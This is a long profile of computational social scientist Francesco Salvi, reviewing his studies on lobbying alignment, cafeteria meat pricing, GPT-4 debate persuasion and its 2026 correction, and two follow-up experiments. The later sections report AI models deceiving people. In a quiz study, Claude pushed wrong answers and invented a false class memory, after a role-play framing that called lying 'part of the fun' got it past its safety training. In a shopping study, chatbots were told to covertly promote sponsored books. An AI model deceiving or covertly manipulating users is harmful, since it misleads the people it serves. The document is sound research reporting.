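# Francesco Salvi: career, research on AI persuasion and public views

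## Education, research posts and collaborators

Francesco Salvi is a computational social scientist who studies human behaviour using large datasets, online experiments and machine learning. He is known mainly for one experiment on persuasion, meaning a change in what someone believes, prefers or chooses. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents when it had a few personal facts about the person it was debating. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to write and converse. Researchers call tailoring an argument to facts about its recipient "personalization", or "microtargeting" when someone does it to influence many people. The team preregistered the experiment, publishing their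 hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Salvi lists about twenty outlets that covered it, including *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel*.

Salvi did that work at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He is no longer an EPFL researcher and has been a PhD student in computer science at Princeton University since autumn 2025.

### Career

Salvi earned a bachelor's degree in physics at the University of Bologna and then a master's at EPFL, where he worked with Robert West in the Data Science Lab. During his studies he was a visiting fellow at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, and an intern at the consultancy Bain & Company and at DemoSquare. DemoSquare is an EPFL spin-off that gives the public access to fifty years of Swiss legislative data and offers companies forecasts of parliamentary votes, according to EPFL's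 *DemoSquare*.

Salvi's website doesn't date either of his degrees or name a master's thesis. The closest thing to a date is on *Let's work together!*, Horta Ribeiro's page for prospective students, which lists Salvi under 2023 among the master's students Horta Ribeiro advised at EPFL. Salvi may have graduated in a different year.

Salvi started at Princeton about a month before announcing it on 3 October 2025. Manoel Horta Ribeiro supervises him. He is affiliated with the university's Center for Information Technology Policy and holds a Gordon Wu Fellowship. In spring 2026 he described himself as a first-year student, so he would have begun his second year that autumn.

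### Collaborators

Salvi's three co-authors on the debate study also link his research posts. West heads the lab where Salvi did his master's. Much of West's work with Horta Ribeiro measures how online platforms and AI tools affect behaviour. They have estimated the effect of YouTube's recommendations, found that taking the social network Parler offline did not reduce its users' activity on other fringe sites, and shown that crowd workers often use LLMs for paid writing tasks.

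Horta Ribeiro earned his doctorate in West's lab in 2024 and joined the Princeton faculty the following year (Schwarz, 2025, *Manoel Horta Ribeiro, expert in social computing, joins the faculty*). He favours field experiments on live platforms. In one, conducted with Reddit, he showed that guiding users as they write a post improved comment quality and reduced moderators' work. More recently, he has studied AI-generated content on such platforms. His group's page at Princeton University also lists Alejandro Cuevas, a postdoctoral fellow and Salvi's co-author on a 2026 study of AI shopping assistants.

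Salvi's link to Trento is Riccardo Gallotti, a physicist who heads FBK's Complex Human Behaviour lab. FBK's *Riccardo Gallotti* lists his subjects as misinformation, decision-making, human mobility and public transport networks. Salvi has two affiliations on the debate article, one shared with West and the other with Gallotti. FBK's catalogue entry for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* lists Salvi under "Investigation" and Gallotti under "Supervision".

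### Lobbying in the European Parliament

Only some of Salvi's papers are about persuasion. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a large comparison of LLMs with paid human persuaders, on which he is second author, as well as papers on politics, medicine, education and food.

The political paper began as a preprint by Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*. Salvi is third of six authors and is credited with contributing equally with Lazar Radojevic. Another author, Victor Kristof, co-founded DemoSquare. The team wanted to find out which lobby groups and members of parliament hold the same views, using only what each side had written or said. The EU keeps a register of lobbyists, but most disclosure is voluntary, and it is hard to learn from the register which members a group has approached.

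The team downloaded documents from lobby websites and used a classifier to pick out English-language position papers, which left 48,970 papers from 2,558 groups. ChatGPT then cut each paper to three or four sentences, and did the same for speeches from the 2014–2019 parliament. Another model turned every summary into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. For a member *m* and a lobby *l*, the score was

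A(m, l) = max (v_s · v_d),

where *s* runs over all the member's speeches, *d* over all the lobby's papers, and v is a text's vector scaled to length one. The pair's score is therefore the similarity of its two best-matching texts.

Texts on the same subject can score as similar even when they take opposite views. A speech in favour of the EU–US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement, scored 0.904 against a position paper that urged the Commission to reject it. In the final version, the team therefore accepted a match only if another model rated the two texts as more likely to agree than to contradict each other.

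There is no list of true alignments to check these scores against, so the team used retweets between members and lobbies, and the meetings that some members disclose. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a linked pair scores higher than an unlinked one, where guessing would give 0.5. The final version scored 0.758 on retweets and 0.774 on meetings. The retweet score was a real gain over the best crude rule, which multiplies the number of texts from each side and scored 0.652. A version of the same rule scored 0.724 on meetings, so comparing the meaning of the texts added rather little there.

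Social and environmental lobbies matched left-leaning political groups, while agriculture, technology and pharmaceutical lobbies matched right-leaning ones. These results are roughly what anyone would expect, so they are more useful as evidence that the method works than as findings about the parliament. Suresh and colleagues also stated that a shared view does not prove influence. By the time the work appeared at a computational linguistics conference, they had dropped "influence" from the title, which became *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP* (Suresh, Radojević and colleagues, 2024).

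### Two projects from the GPT-4 era

Salvi had smaller parts in two large EPFL projects, both now of mainly historical interest. For *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) further trained Llama-2, Meta's openly released LLM, on 48.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), almost all from medical papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. Salvi is sixth of twenty authors. The model scored 70.2% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Across the team's medical benchmarks, it beat GPT-3.5 and came within 5% of GPT-4. The team advised against medical use without further testing, including randomized trials. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) describe EPFL's successor model in *Fully Open Meditron*, which Salvi did not co-author.

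The other project tested how much of an EPFL degree an AI assistant could pass. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), Borges, Foroutan and colleagues put 5,579 questions from 50 courses to GPT-4, using eight prompting methods. The most common of the eight answers was correct for 65.8% of questions, and at least one was correct for 85.1%. GPT-4 also marked the open answers, and was about 2.75% more generous than humans on a sample that both marked. Salvi belonged to a "Grader Consortium" of 22 people and described his part as "my small contribution to the evaluation efforts". West and Horta Ribeiro were in the corresponding group for data.

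### The cafeteria experiment

In the fourth project, *Carrot, stick, or both?*, Salvi, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested whether prices could move diners from meat to vegetarian meals. Salvi led the work at EPFL and is first of five authors, with West last. The study measured what people bought, whereas the debate study had relied on what participants said they agreed with.

Earlier field experiments had mostly used a single cafeteria or a remote site, where diners who disliked the new prices had few alternatives. EPFL has twelve cafeterias, plus food trucks and off-campus options a few minutes' walk away. The team changed prices in only four of the cafeterias, which together accounted for about half of campus cafeteria sales.

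The experiment ran for six weeks, from 28 October to 6 December 2024, with a different pricing scheme each fortnight. Two of the four cafeterias had the new prices in the first week of each fortnight and the other two in the second, so each served as its own control. Caterers repeated each weekday's menu across the two weeks, with occasional mistakes. Tuesdays were excluded because the whole campus serves only vegetarian food that day. Each purchase had an anonymous customer number, so the team could compare the same person's choices at different prices while adjusting for the date. A Swiss company estimated each meal's greenhouse gas emissions from its ingredients. The dataset has 40,087 transactions from all twelve cafeterias, including 20,218 from the four in the experiment.

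| Scheme | Price change (Swiss francs) | Vegetarian share of meals | Emissions per meal (CO₂ equivalent) | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prices | none | 41.0% | 1.64 kg | – | – |
| Discount | vegetarian −2.50 | 41.8%* | 1.61 kg* | +7.0%* | −8.9% |
| Surcharge | meat or fish +2.50 | 52.0% | 1.52 kg | −12.3% | −5.5%* |
| Combined | vegetarian −1.20, meat or fish +1.20 | 47.8% | 1.46 kg | −3.6%* | −6.7%* |

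*Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

The discount cost the cafeterias money and left diets roughly unchanged. The surcharge changed choices most, raising the vegetarian share by 26.4% in relative terms, but it also drove customers away. In the eight cafeterias that had kept their old prices, sales rose by 14.9% during the surcharge fortnight and the vegetarian share fell by 8.6%. Salvi and colleagues infer that many people who wanted meat went where it was cheaper. By their account, this cancelled the climate benefit, because emissions per meal fell by 7.4% in the cafeterias with the surcharge but rose by 12.1% in the others, which together sold about as much.

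That some diners moved seems likely. How many is much less clear. The eight other cafeterias had no matched menus, and the baseline for them came from September and early October, so Salvi and colleagues themselves call the emissions part of this result suggestive. The sales figures do not quite fit together either. In any one week the surcharge applied in two cafeterias, with roughly a quarter of campus sales between them, so a 12.3% drop there comes to about 3% of the campus total. A 14.9% rise in cafeterias with half the sales comes to about 7%. Migration can explain less than half of that, and the season or plain noise has to supply the rest. (The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from 1.5% to 28.3%, so a much smaller true figure is possible.)

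The team judged the combined scheme the best. It raised the vegetarian share by 16.6%, cut emissions per meal by 11.3%, and produced no detectable shift of customers to other cafeterias. They calculate that using it in all EPFL cafeterias in 2024 would have saved about 335 tonnes of emissions, or 13% of the university's food footprint.

Their claim that it is also economically viable is weaker. The estimated loss of revenue, 6.7%, is slightly larger than the surcharge's, and the confidence interval extends to 16.8%, so the experiment was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to a caterer. Every cafeteria also went through the three schemes in the same order, so comparing the schemes partly means comparing late October with early December. The emissions intervals for the surcharge and the combined scheme overlap heavily, so it is unclear which saves more per meal where it applies.

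Students responded more than staff, probably because staff earn more. Under the combined scheme, the increase in vegetarian choices was 12.2 percentage points smaller among staff. The team detected no difference in response to the prices between people who had chosen meat for at least three-quarters of their earlier meals and those who seldom ate it.

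## The GPT-4 debate study and its 2026 correction

Salvi and his co-authors tested whether GPT-4 persuades people better than another person does in a debate, and whether having a few facts about the listener helps. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had those facts, but the result was inconclusive when it didn't. The study originally reported that having the facts helped, but in September 2026 the team corrected a calculation and withdrew that conclusion.

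### One debate, step by step

Participants first completed a short survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the team's web platform randomly assigned each person who had finished the survey a condition, an opponent, a topic and a side to argue. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and nobody told participants which.

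Before learning which side they would argue, participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The debate followed a simplified competitive format, with four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards participants rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI. The researchers then told them the answer. The median participant took 16 minutes and earned $3.15.

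*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, reproduces GPT-4's instructions in full. The researchers limited the model to one or two sentences per stage and told it not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. In the personalized condition, they also gave it the opponent's six survey answers, with political orientation marked "important!", and told it to use them "astutely" but never mention them. Humans in the equivalent condition saw the same six answers.

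### Topics and conditions

The team chose the 30 topics from a pool of 60, which US residents rated on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site. They dropped the ten topics that divided raters least, then the 20 that were hardest to debate. They sorted the rest into three groups of ten by opinion strength, measured as the average distance of individual scores from the neutral score of 3. The low-strength group included whether the penny should stay in circulation, the medium group whether scientists should use animals in research, and the high-strength group whether students should wear school uniforms.

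The study had a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Participants debated a human or GPT-4, the opponent either had or did not have their survey answers, and the topic was of low, medium or high strength. Each of the 12 conditions had 50 debates, for a total of 600. Half of these were between two humans, so the study needed 900 participants.

The main analysis uses only 750 of the participants. When one human had the other's survey answers, Salvi and colleagues counted only the person whose answers had been shared, because the other person's opponent had no such information. The team also threw out 33 debates and reran them with new people. Twenty showed signs of plagiarism or of a participant using an LLM, and in the other 13 someone had left answers empty, incomplete or nonsensical.

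### From preprint to journal article

The team preregistered the study on 18 December 2023 and posted the preprint on 21 March 2024. At that point they had 820 participants and reported that personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.7%. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version online on 19 May 2025, with 900 participants and an increase of 81.2%.

The two figures are close because they come from largely the same data. By March 2024 the team had finished all 150 debates for three of the four combinations of opponent and information. For the fourth, in which a human opponent had the survey answers, they had finished 110, and the remaining 40 supplied the 80 extra participants. The journal version therefore completed the original experiment and was not an independent replication of the headline result.

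The study also departed from its preregistered plan, which had nine conditions and made the group of human debaters with survey answers optional. Salvi and colleagues ran that part in full and revised their description of the design to include it. They report that the original nine-condition analysis gave consistent results.

### Results

To measure persuasion, the team first converted every rating so that a higher number meant agreeing more with the opponent. For someone arguing against the proposition, the rating *A* stayed as it was. For someone arguing in favour, it became 6 − *A*. They then fitted a model that can be written as

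log [P(Y > a) / P(Y ≤ a)] = α_a + γ_a · X + β_T,

where *X* is the converted rating before the debate, *Y* the rating after it, and *a* any of the cut-offs from 1 to 4. The fraction on the left is the odds of ending above the cut-off. The term β_T is the effect of condition *T*, set to zero for ordinary debates between humans, and e raised to the power β_T is the odds ratio. The model thus compares people who started from the same rating, and it assumes that a condition multiplies the odds by the same amount at every cut-off.

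| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement, relative to an ordinary human opponent | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with survey answers | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with survey answers | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

*P* is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the condition had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, and only personalized GPT-4 met that threshold. The other two intervals are wide. GPT-4 without personal data could plausibly have been somewhat worse than a human or much better, so Salvi and colleagues' phrase "on par with humans" is more definite than the data allow.

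The shifts in opinion were small in absolute terms. In the preprint data, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's view. Salvi and colleagues suspect this is partly because people persuaded themselves by writing out their own case first. Those who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards its view. The gap of 0.36 points is solid, and a simpler regression in the journal version gives the same figure (95% CI 0.12 to 0.60). But the 0.14-point shift alone, with 150 participants and a standard deviation of 1.18, is too small to distinguish from no movement. Much of GPT-4's advantage was that debating it did not harden people's opinions the way debating a human did.

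On high-strength topics, the estimate for personalized GPT-4 fell to +64.2% and was no longer significant (95% CI −14.7% to +216.1%, P = 0.14). The conclusion that people with firm opinions resist the AI would rest mostly on prior expectation.

The 81.2% figure is well inside the interval, and each group of topics has only a third of the data. In the preregistered nine-condition analysis, the effect was significant in all three groups.

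The grouping is also doubtful. The low-strength group included abortion and the death penalty, while the high-strength group included arts education. Only 20 people had rated each topic, and Salvi and colleagues found in the preprint that the groups correlated "very poorly" with how strongly the participants themselves felt.

GPT-4's arguments were more analytical, relied more on facts and were harder to read than those of human debaters. Humans wrote more, told more stories, said "I" and "you" more often, and appealed more to trust and to what they had in common with their opponent. Some of these differences follow from the prompts, which kept GPT-4 brief and discouraged it from addressing its opponent. Having the survey answers made no visible difference to the style of either.

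Participants recognised GPT-4 about three times out of four, but when the opponent was human they did no better than chance (52.0% correct). Those who believed they had faced an AI also moved further towards their opponent's view (odds +37.4%, 95% CI +3.0% to +83.3%). Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede to a machine, or that strong arguments may have made them suspect they were facing one. When the team adjusted for these beliefs, the effect of personalized GPT-4 was still +70.2%. The adjustment is imperfect because participants guessed after the debate, so their guesses could already reflect how convincing they had found their opponent.

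### What an 81.2% increase in odds means

An 81.2% increase in the odds corresponds to a smaller percentage increase in the number of people persuaded. Suppose 30% of people who debate a human end up on their opponent's side, at 4 or 5 on the converted scale. Their odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Personalized GPT-4 multiplies the odds by 1.812, to about 0.78, which converts to a share of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%. That is 14 more people in every hundred. Across the confidence interval, the share would range from 35% to 53%.

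The study's other well-known number, 64.4%, is the same result in another form:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%.

To see where this comes from, take one participant who debated personalized GPT-4 and one who debated a human, both from the example above. In about 31% of such pairs (0.44 × 0.70), only the first ends up on the opponent's side. In about 17% (0.30 × 0.56), only the second does. In the remaining pairs, just over half, both do or neither does, so the two opponents were equally persuasive. Leaving out those ties, GPT-4 comes out ahead in 31 of every 48 pairs, or about 64%. (The formula is exact for a yes-or-no outcome like this one. On a five-point scale the same odds ratio would usually give a slightly lower figure.)

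In the example, the AI is more persuasive in 31% of all pairs, so it is wrong to say that it won 64.4% of its debates. The debates also had no winners, since each pair consists of two people from separate debates. Salvi and colleagues state in their abstract that the figure applies only to pairs in which AI and humans "were not equally persuasive". The publisher's press release omitted this condition and described GPT-4 as more persuasive "64% of the time". The summary above that release, on Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, called GPT-4 "64% more persuasive", a different claim with no basis in the study.

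### The September 2026 correction

Showing that personalization helped requires a direct test of GPT-4 with the survey answers against GPT-4 without them. In the table above, personalized GPT-4 beat humans significantly and plain GPT-4 did not, but this doesn't establish that the personal data made the difference. One result can fall just inside the significance threshold and another outside it without the two differing reliably from each other.

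The article reported such a test in one sentence, with P = 0.04, the same value as in the preprint. On that basis, the team wrote that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it. On 3 September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The team reran the analysis "with the correct reference category" and got P = 0.0678. The estimated advantage of personalization is +48.7% in the odds (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%).

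The error affected only the test of whether chance could explain the advantage. It did not affect the size of the advantage, which can be calculated from the original article by dividing GPT-4's odds ratio with the data, 1.812, by its odds ratio without the data, 1.219. Salvi and colleagues do not say who found the error. Their correction also fixes four places where the symbol for the rating before the debate was printed as the symbol for the rating after it, and makes similar fixes in the supplement.

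After the correction, the experiment can no longer be cited as proof that personalization makes GPT-4 more persuasive. In the corrected article, the team writes that it "cannot conclusively establish" this from the comparison, and urges caution in attributing the result to personalization rather than to GPT-4's general persuasiveness. The comparison with humans still holds, because the correction did not change the +81.2% estimate or its confidence interval.

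The change in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 only slightly weakens the evidence. Even the original value was not strong support for the word "strongly". The new value doesn't show that personalization is useless, since the best estimate still favours it and the interval runs from a slight disadvantage to more than double the odds. The team blames the small samples, which is reasonable because the test compares just 150 people with another 150.

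The corrected article still includes the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did, which perhaps should have been removed or at least reworded. Testing this claim means comparing the effect of having the survey answers for GPT-4 (+48.7%) and for humans (−15.7%). Neither effect is significant, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between them right at the 0.05 threshold, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

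In the original article, Salvi and colleagues could not explain why personalized GPT-4 did better even though its writing looked the same by every measure they tried. They guessed that it had picked different issues to raise. That may be right, but the correction makes chance a plausible explanation too.

Other research could not easily replace the debate study's findings. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found seven studies up to May 2025 that compared LLMs directly with human persuaders and met its criteria. The debate study was the only one that included personalization.

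### Limitations

Salvi and colleagues list four limitations and could check only the first against their data. The first is that the platform assigned sides at random, so many people had to argue for positions they did not hold, which may have made the human opponents weaker. The team added the human opponents' prior opinions to the model and found no significant effect (P = 0.22). When they kept only the opponents who argued for what they already believed, personalized GPT-4's advantage grew to +122.8%. This supports the direction of the result, but the sample was small and the interval runs from +6.2% to +367.3%. The team would still like to see a version of the study that pairs people who really disagree.

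The rigid format is a bigger problem for applying the result to social media. The debates were anonymous and ran in timed stages, but online arguments have no such stages, and people often know something about who they are talking to. No reanalysis can fix that, and Salvi and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, not a realistic estimate of how persuasive LLMs are in real-world settings.

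Time limits probably hurt the humans. They had four minutes to think of and type an opening argument, and those given their opponent's survey answers had to read and use them in that time. The −15.7% for humans with personal data is therefore especially hard to interpret, because it may reflect a lack of time more than a lack of skill. GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences, so it is unclear which side would have gained more from looser rules, and the team did not test this.

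Finally, the participants were volunteers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. They knew they were in an experiment, and they differ from both the US population and social media users. They were also ordinary people, paid for finishing a debate whether or not they persuaded anyone. The study therefore gives little indication of how GPT-4 would fare against a professional, and the team suggested recruiting competitive debaters and political campaigners. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since compared newer AI systems with skilled and highly motivated people and found the AI systems more persuasive.

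## Later experiments with paid persuaders and AI shopping assistants

Human debaters in the GPT-4 study earned the same whether or not they changed anyone's mind, and the study measured persuasion by asking participants how much they agreed. Salvi has since worked on two experiments that measure persuasion by what people choose when money or a book is at stake. One of them also paid its human persuaders for results.

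### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take an online quiz while a chat partner tried to steer their answers. Philipp Schoenegger, then at the London School of Economics, led the team of forty. The latest version adds a second experiment and has a more cautious title, *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Jiacheng Liu is now first author, and Salvi is still second.

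The main experiment took place on 10 February 2025 with 1,242 US participants from Prolific. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired the true answer with an invented one, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, the platform randomly assigned the persuader to push for the right or the wrong answer. Persuaders knew the right answer except on forecasts, where they saw the recent trend instead. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and that the advice might not help them.

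Everyone earned £5. The 50 most successful of about 350 human persuaders received another £10, as did the most accurate quiz takers.

| Persuader's goal | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a human | Difference in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | +3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | +10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Both together | 67.5% | 59.9% | +7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |

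People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human.

Claude's advantage in misleading people held up in all the team's checks, but its advantage in helping them stopped being significant (P = 0.11) once the team dropped the 12 questions that over 90% of people had answered correctly on their own. The second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about conspiracy theories and personal finance. DeepSeek beat the human persuaders only at misleading, perhaps partly because people who already know 70% of the answers have more room to get worse than to get better. The second experiment appears to have had no human persuaders of its own,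 so DeepSeek was probably compared with those from the first experiment, which used partly different questions.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question, while the humans did about as well at the end of the quiz as at the beginning. The decline came from the misleading advice. People who had once resisted a wrong answer from an LLM were less likely to follow its advice afterwards, but Schoenegger and colleagues found no such effect for human persuaders. A ten-question quiz may overstate how well an AI could keep misleading the same person, at least where that person can sometimes spot a false claim.

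The LLMs wrote longer and more complex messages than the humans and sounded more certain. Claude used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", which statistically explained part of its advantage, though the team had not planned this analysis in advance. The models were also good at inventing details. In a sample conversation about Darwin's ship, the *Beagle*, Claude told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. In another, a human persuader insisted that the ship was called the *Terrier*, after the boat builder's favourite breed.

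Schoenegger and colleagues correctly conclude that safety training did not stop the models from misleading people. However, the instructions described the quiz as a role-playing game with a consenting partner and called lying "part of the fun". This framing was enough to get Claude to lie about trivia. The experiment gives little indication of what Claude would do if the deception looked harmful.

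The experiment only partly fixes the debate study's incentive problem. A one-in-seven chance of £10 gave the persuaders a real reason to try, but they were ordinary Prolific users with no particular skill. The quiz takers also had little attachment to their answers, which probably made them easier to persuade than people arguing about politics. The team debriefed them at the end and didn't check whether they still believed the wrong answers later.

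### The shopping experiment

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether an AI shopping assistant could steer people towards products that a seller wanted to promote. Companies had begun putting ads into AI assistants, and OpenAI was testing them in ChatGPT, though its chief executive had once called ads a "last resort". Salvi built the platform and collected and analysed the data.

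The 2,012 participants were US residents who read eBooks at least one or two days in a typical week. Each could choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and expected to receive it after the study. Some used an ordinary search page, while the others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which searched the catalogue and showed five books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five models current in January 2026, assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2.

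The platform randomly marked one in five of the books shown as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better and no better suited to the reader than the rest. People choosing purely on merit would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and any higher rate is due to the promotion.

There were five conditions, each with about 400 people. The first three ran from 19 to 26 January 2026 and the last two from 9 to 11 February, as a separate preregistered study.

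| Condition | How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Top of each results page, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | Shown first, with the catalogue's own description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | Model told to push them strongly and not reveal it | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | Model told to push them strongly; advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
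| Subtle chat | Model told to push them without raising suspicion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books at the top of the search results had almost no effect, and the neutral chatbot was not reliably different from search. Telling the model to persuade raised the sponsored share by 34.4 points over the neutral chat (95% CI 25.4 to 43.3). Participants were randomly assigned to these conditions within the same study, so the instruction almost certainly caused the increase.

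Salvi and colleagues also argue that persuasion is a general ability of current frontier models, because no two models differed significantly within any condition. But with only about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could detect only very large differences. In the subtle chat, the sponsored share ranged from 28.7% with DeepSeek to 50.6% with Gemini, and DeepSeek's interval (18.7% to 38.8%) includes the 20% expected by chance. All five models could clearly persuade when told to do so openly and strongly, but it is less clear whether all of them can do it discreetly.

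### What participants noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection accuracy was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Those who said no scored zero.

The 17.9% for the persuasive chat is therefore an average score that includes the many people who didn't notice the promotion. Only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but they correctly picked the book the model was promoting 80.1% of the time.

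Some reports of bias were guesses. In the search condition, 11.7% of people reported bias, and their picks were barely better than chance. In the subtle chat condition, 14.6% reported bias, which is not reliably higher. The instruction to avoid suspicion therefore seems to have worked, but also to have reduced sponsored choices by about a third.

### The evidence on "Sponsored" labels

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that a warning and labels would reduce sponsored choices. The share of sponsored choices fell by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and they concluded that such measures do "remarkably little" against AI persuasion. The experiment does support a weaker claim, that labels leave most of the effect in place, because the sponsored share was still 28.6 points higher in the labelled chat than in the neutral chat. That gap is too large to be explained by chance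 or by a difference between January and February.

The experiment does not rule out an effect from labels. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, the 95% interval for their effect runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. A 15-point fall would undo more than two-fifths of what persuasion added over the neutral chat, and a regulator would probably consider that worthwhile. The team chose its sample size to detect differences of about 10 points, so the experiment would usually miss a true effect of five or six.

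The comparison is also between two separate studies, and volunteers were not randomly assigned to the persuasive chat in January or the labelled chat in February. Any differences between the two groups, or between the versions of the models that developers served each month, could have made the labels look less or more effective than they are. The instructions to the model also changed, since the labelled version no longer demanded secrecy.

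The results for individual models make the average harder to interpret. The sponsored share was lower in the labelled chats than in the persuasive ones by 12 to 14 points for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini and by 3 for Qwen, but it was 12 points higher for GPT-5.2. Perhaps GPT-5.2 promoted books more strongly once it no longer had to hide the sponsorship. The increase could also easily be noise, and leaving out one model after seeing the results can produce a false effect. A study that randomly assigned people to labelled and unlabelled versions at the same time, with more people per model, could settle this.

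The detection score is even less informative about the labels. Salvi and colleagues write that nearly two in three people in the labelled chat failed to identify the promoted books, but they asked people about "bias" and never asked which books were sponsored. Someone who had read the warning and seen every label could reasonably report noticing no bias, because the shop had been open about the promotion, and would then score zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have registered the labels without connecting them to bias in the chatbot's advice.

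Neither their search page nor the neutral chat had labels, so the experiment cannot show whether labels work worse against a persuasive chatbot than against ordinary advertising. The team cites a 2018 study by Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues as evidence that many people also have trouble recognising ads on search engines.

### The book or the dollar

Participants next chose between keeping their book and taking an extra dollar. The team offered $1 because almost everyone in pilot tests took the money when offered $2. After participants chose, the team told them which books had been sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them choose again.

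| Condition | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the debriefing | Keepers who switched to the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 |
| Persuasive chat | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 |
| Labelled chat | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 |
| Subtle chat | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 |

(In the end the team could not deliver the eBooks and paid out their retail price instead. They found this out only after collecting the data, so it could not have affected anyone's choice.)

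The first column shows no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models "generated genuine conviction", since people who had given in to pressure would have been quick to take the cash. The result counts against the idea that persuaded people immediately regretted their choice, but the data are too imprecise to show that they were as convinced as people who used search. Compared with search, the persuasive chat could have lowered the share of people who turned down the cash by as much as 4.7 points or raised it by as much as 13.8.

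The measure is also a poor guide to whether the chosen book suited people. It compares that book with a dollar rather than with the book they would have chosen without the sales talk. Nobody had read the book yet, so a flattering description could raise both the chance of choosing it and the chance of keeping it. The figures include the 39% of people in the persuasive chat who chose a book that was not sponsored. In every condition, most people preferred the dollar to a book worth several times as much, so most had little attachment to the book they chose.

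The debriefing, which told participants how the chatbot had influenced them, lowered the share who kept their book by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. The preregistered prediction was no change. Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest, but it looks larger as a share of those who had kept their book. Most of them stuck with their choice, but about one in six switched to the dollar, compared with one in thirteen after search.

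The team suggests that trust built through conversation may be "uniquely fragile" once people learn of the commercial motive, because keeping rates fell significantly in all the chat conditions but not after search. The neutral chat is the fairest comparison because it involved conversation without persuasion. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, its drop of 3.2 points is not reliably different from the search page's 1.2. The larger drops in the other chats may have more to do with people having been manipulated than with their having talked to a chatbot.

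### How the models persuaded

Two researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven tactics the models had used, six to promote a book and five to disparage one. Three newer LLMs then checked every book description in the 1,207 persuasive conversations for each tactic, and the team counted a tactic only when all three found it. On a test sample, the results closely matched the researchers' judgments.

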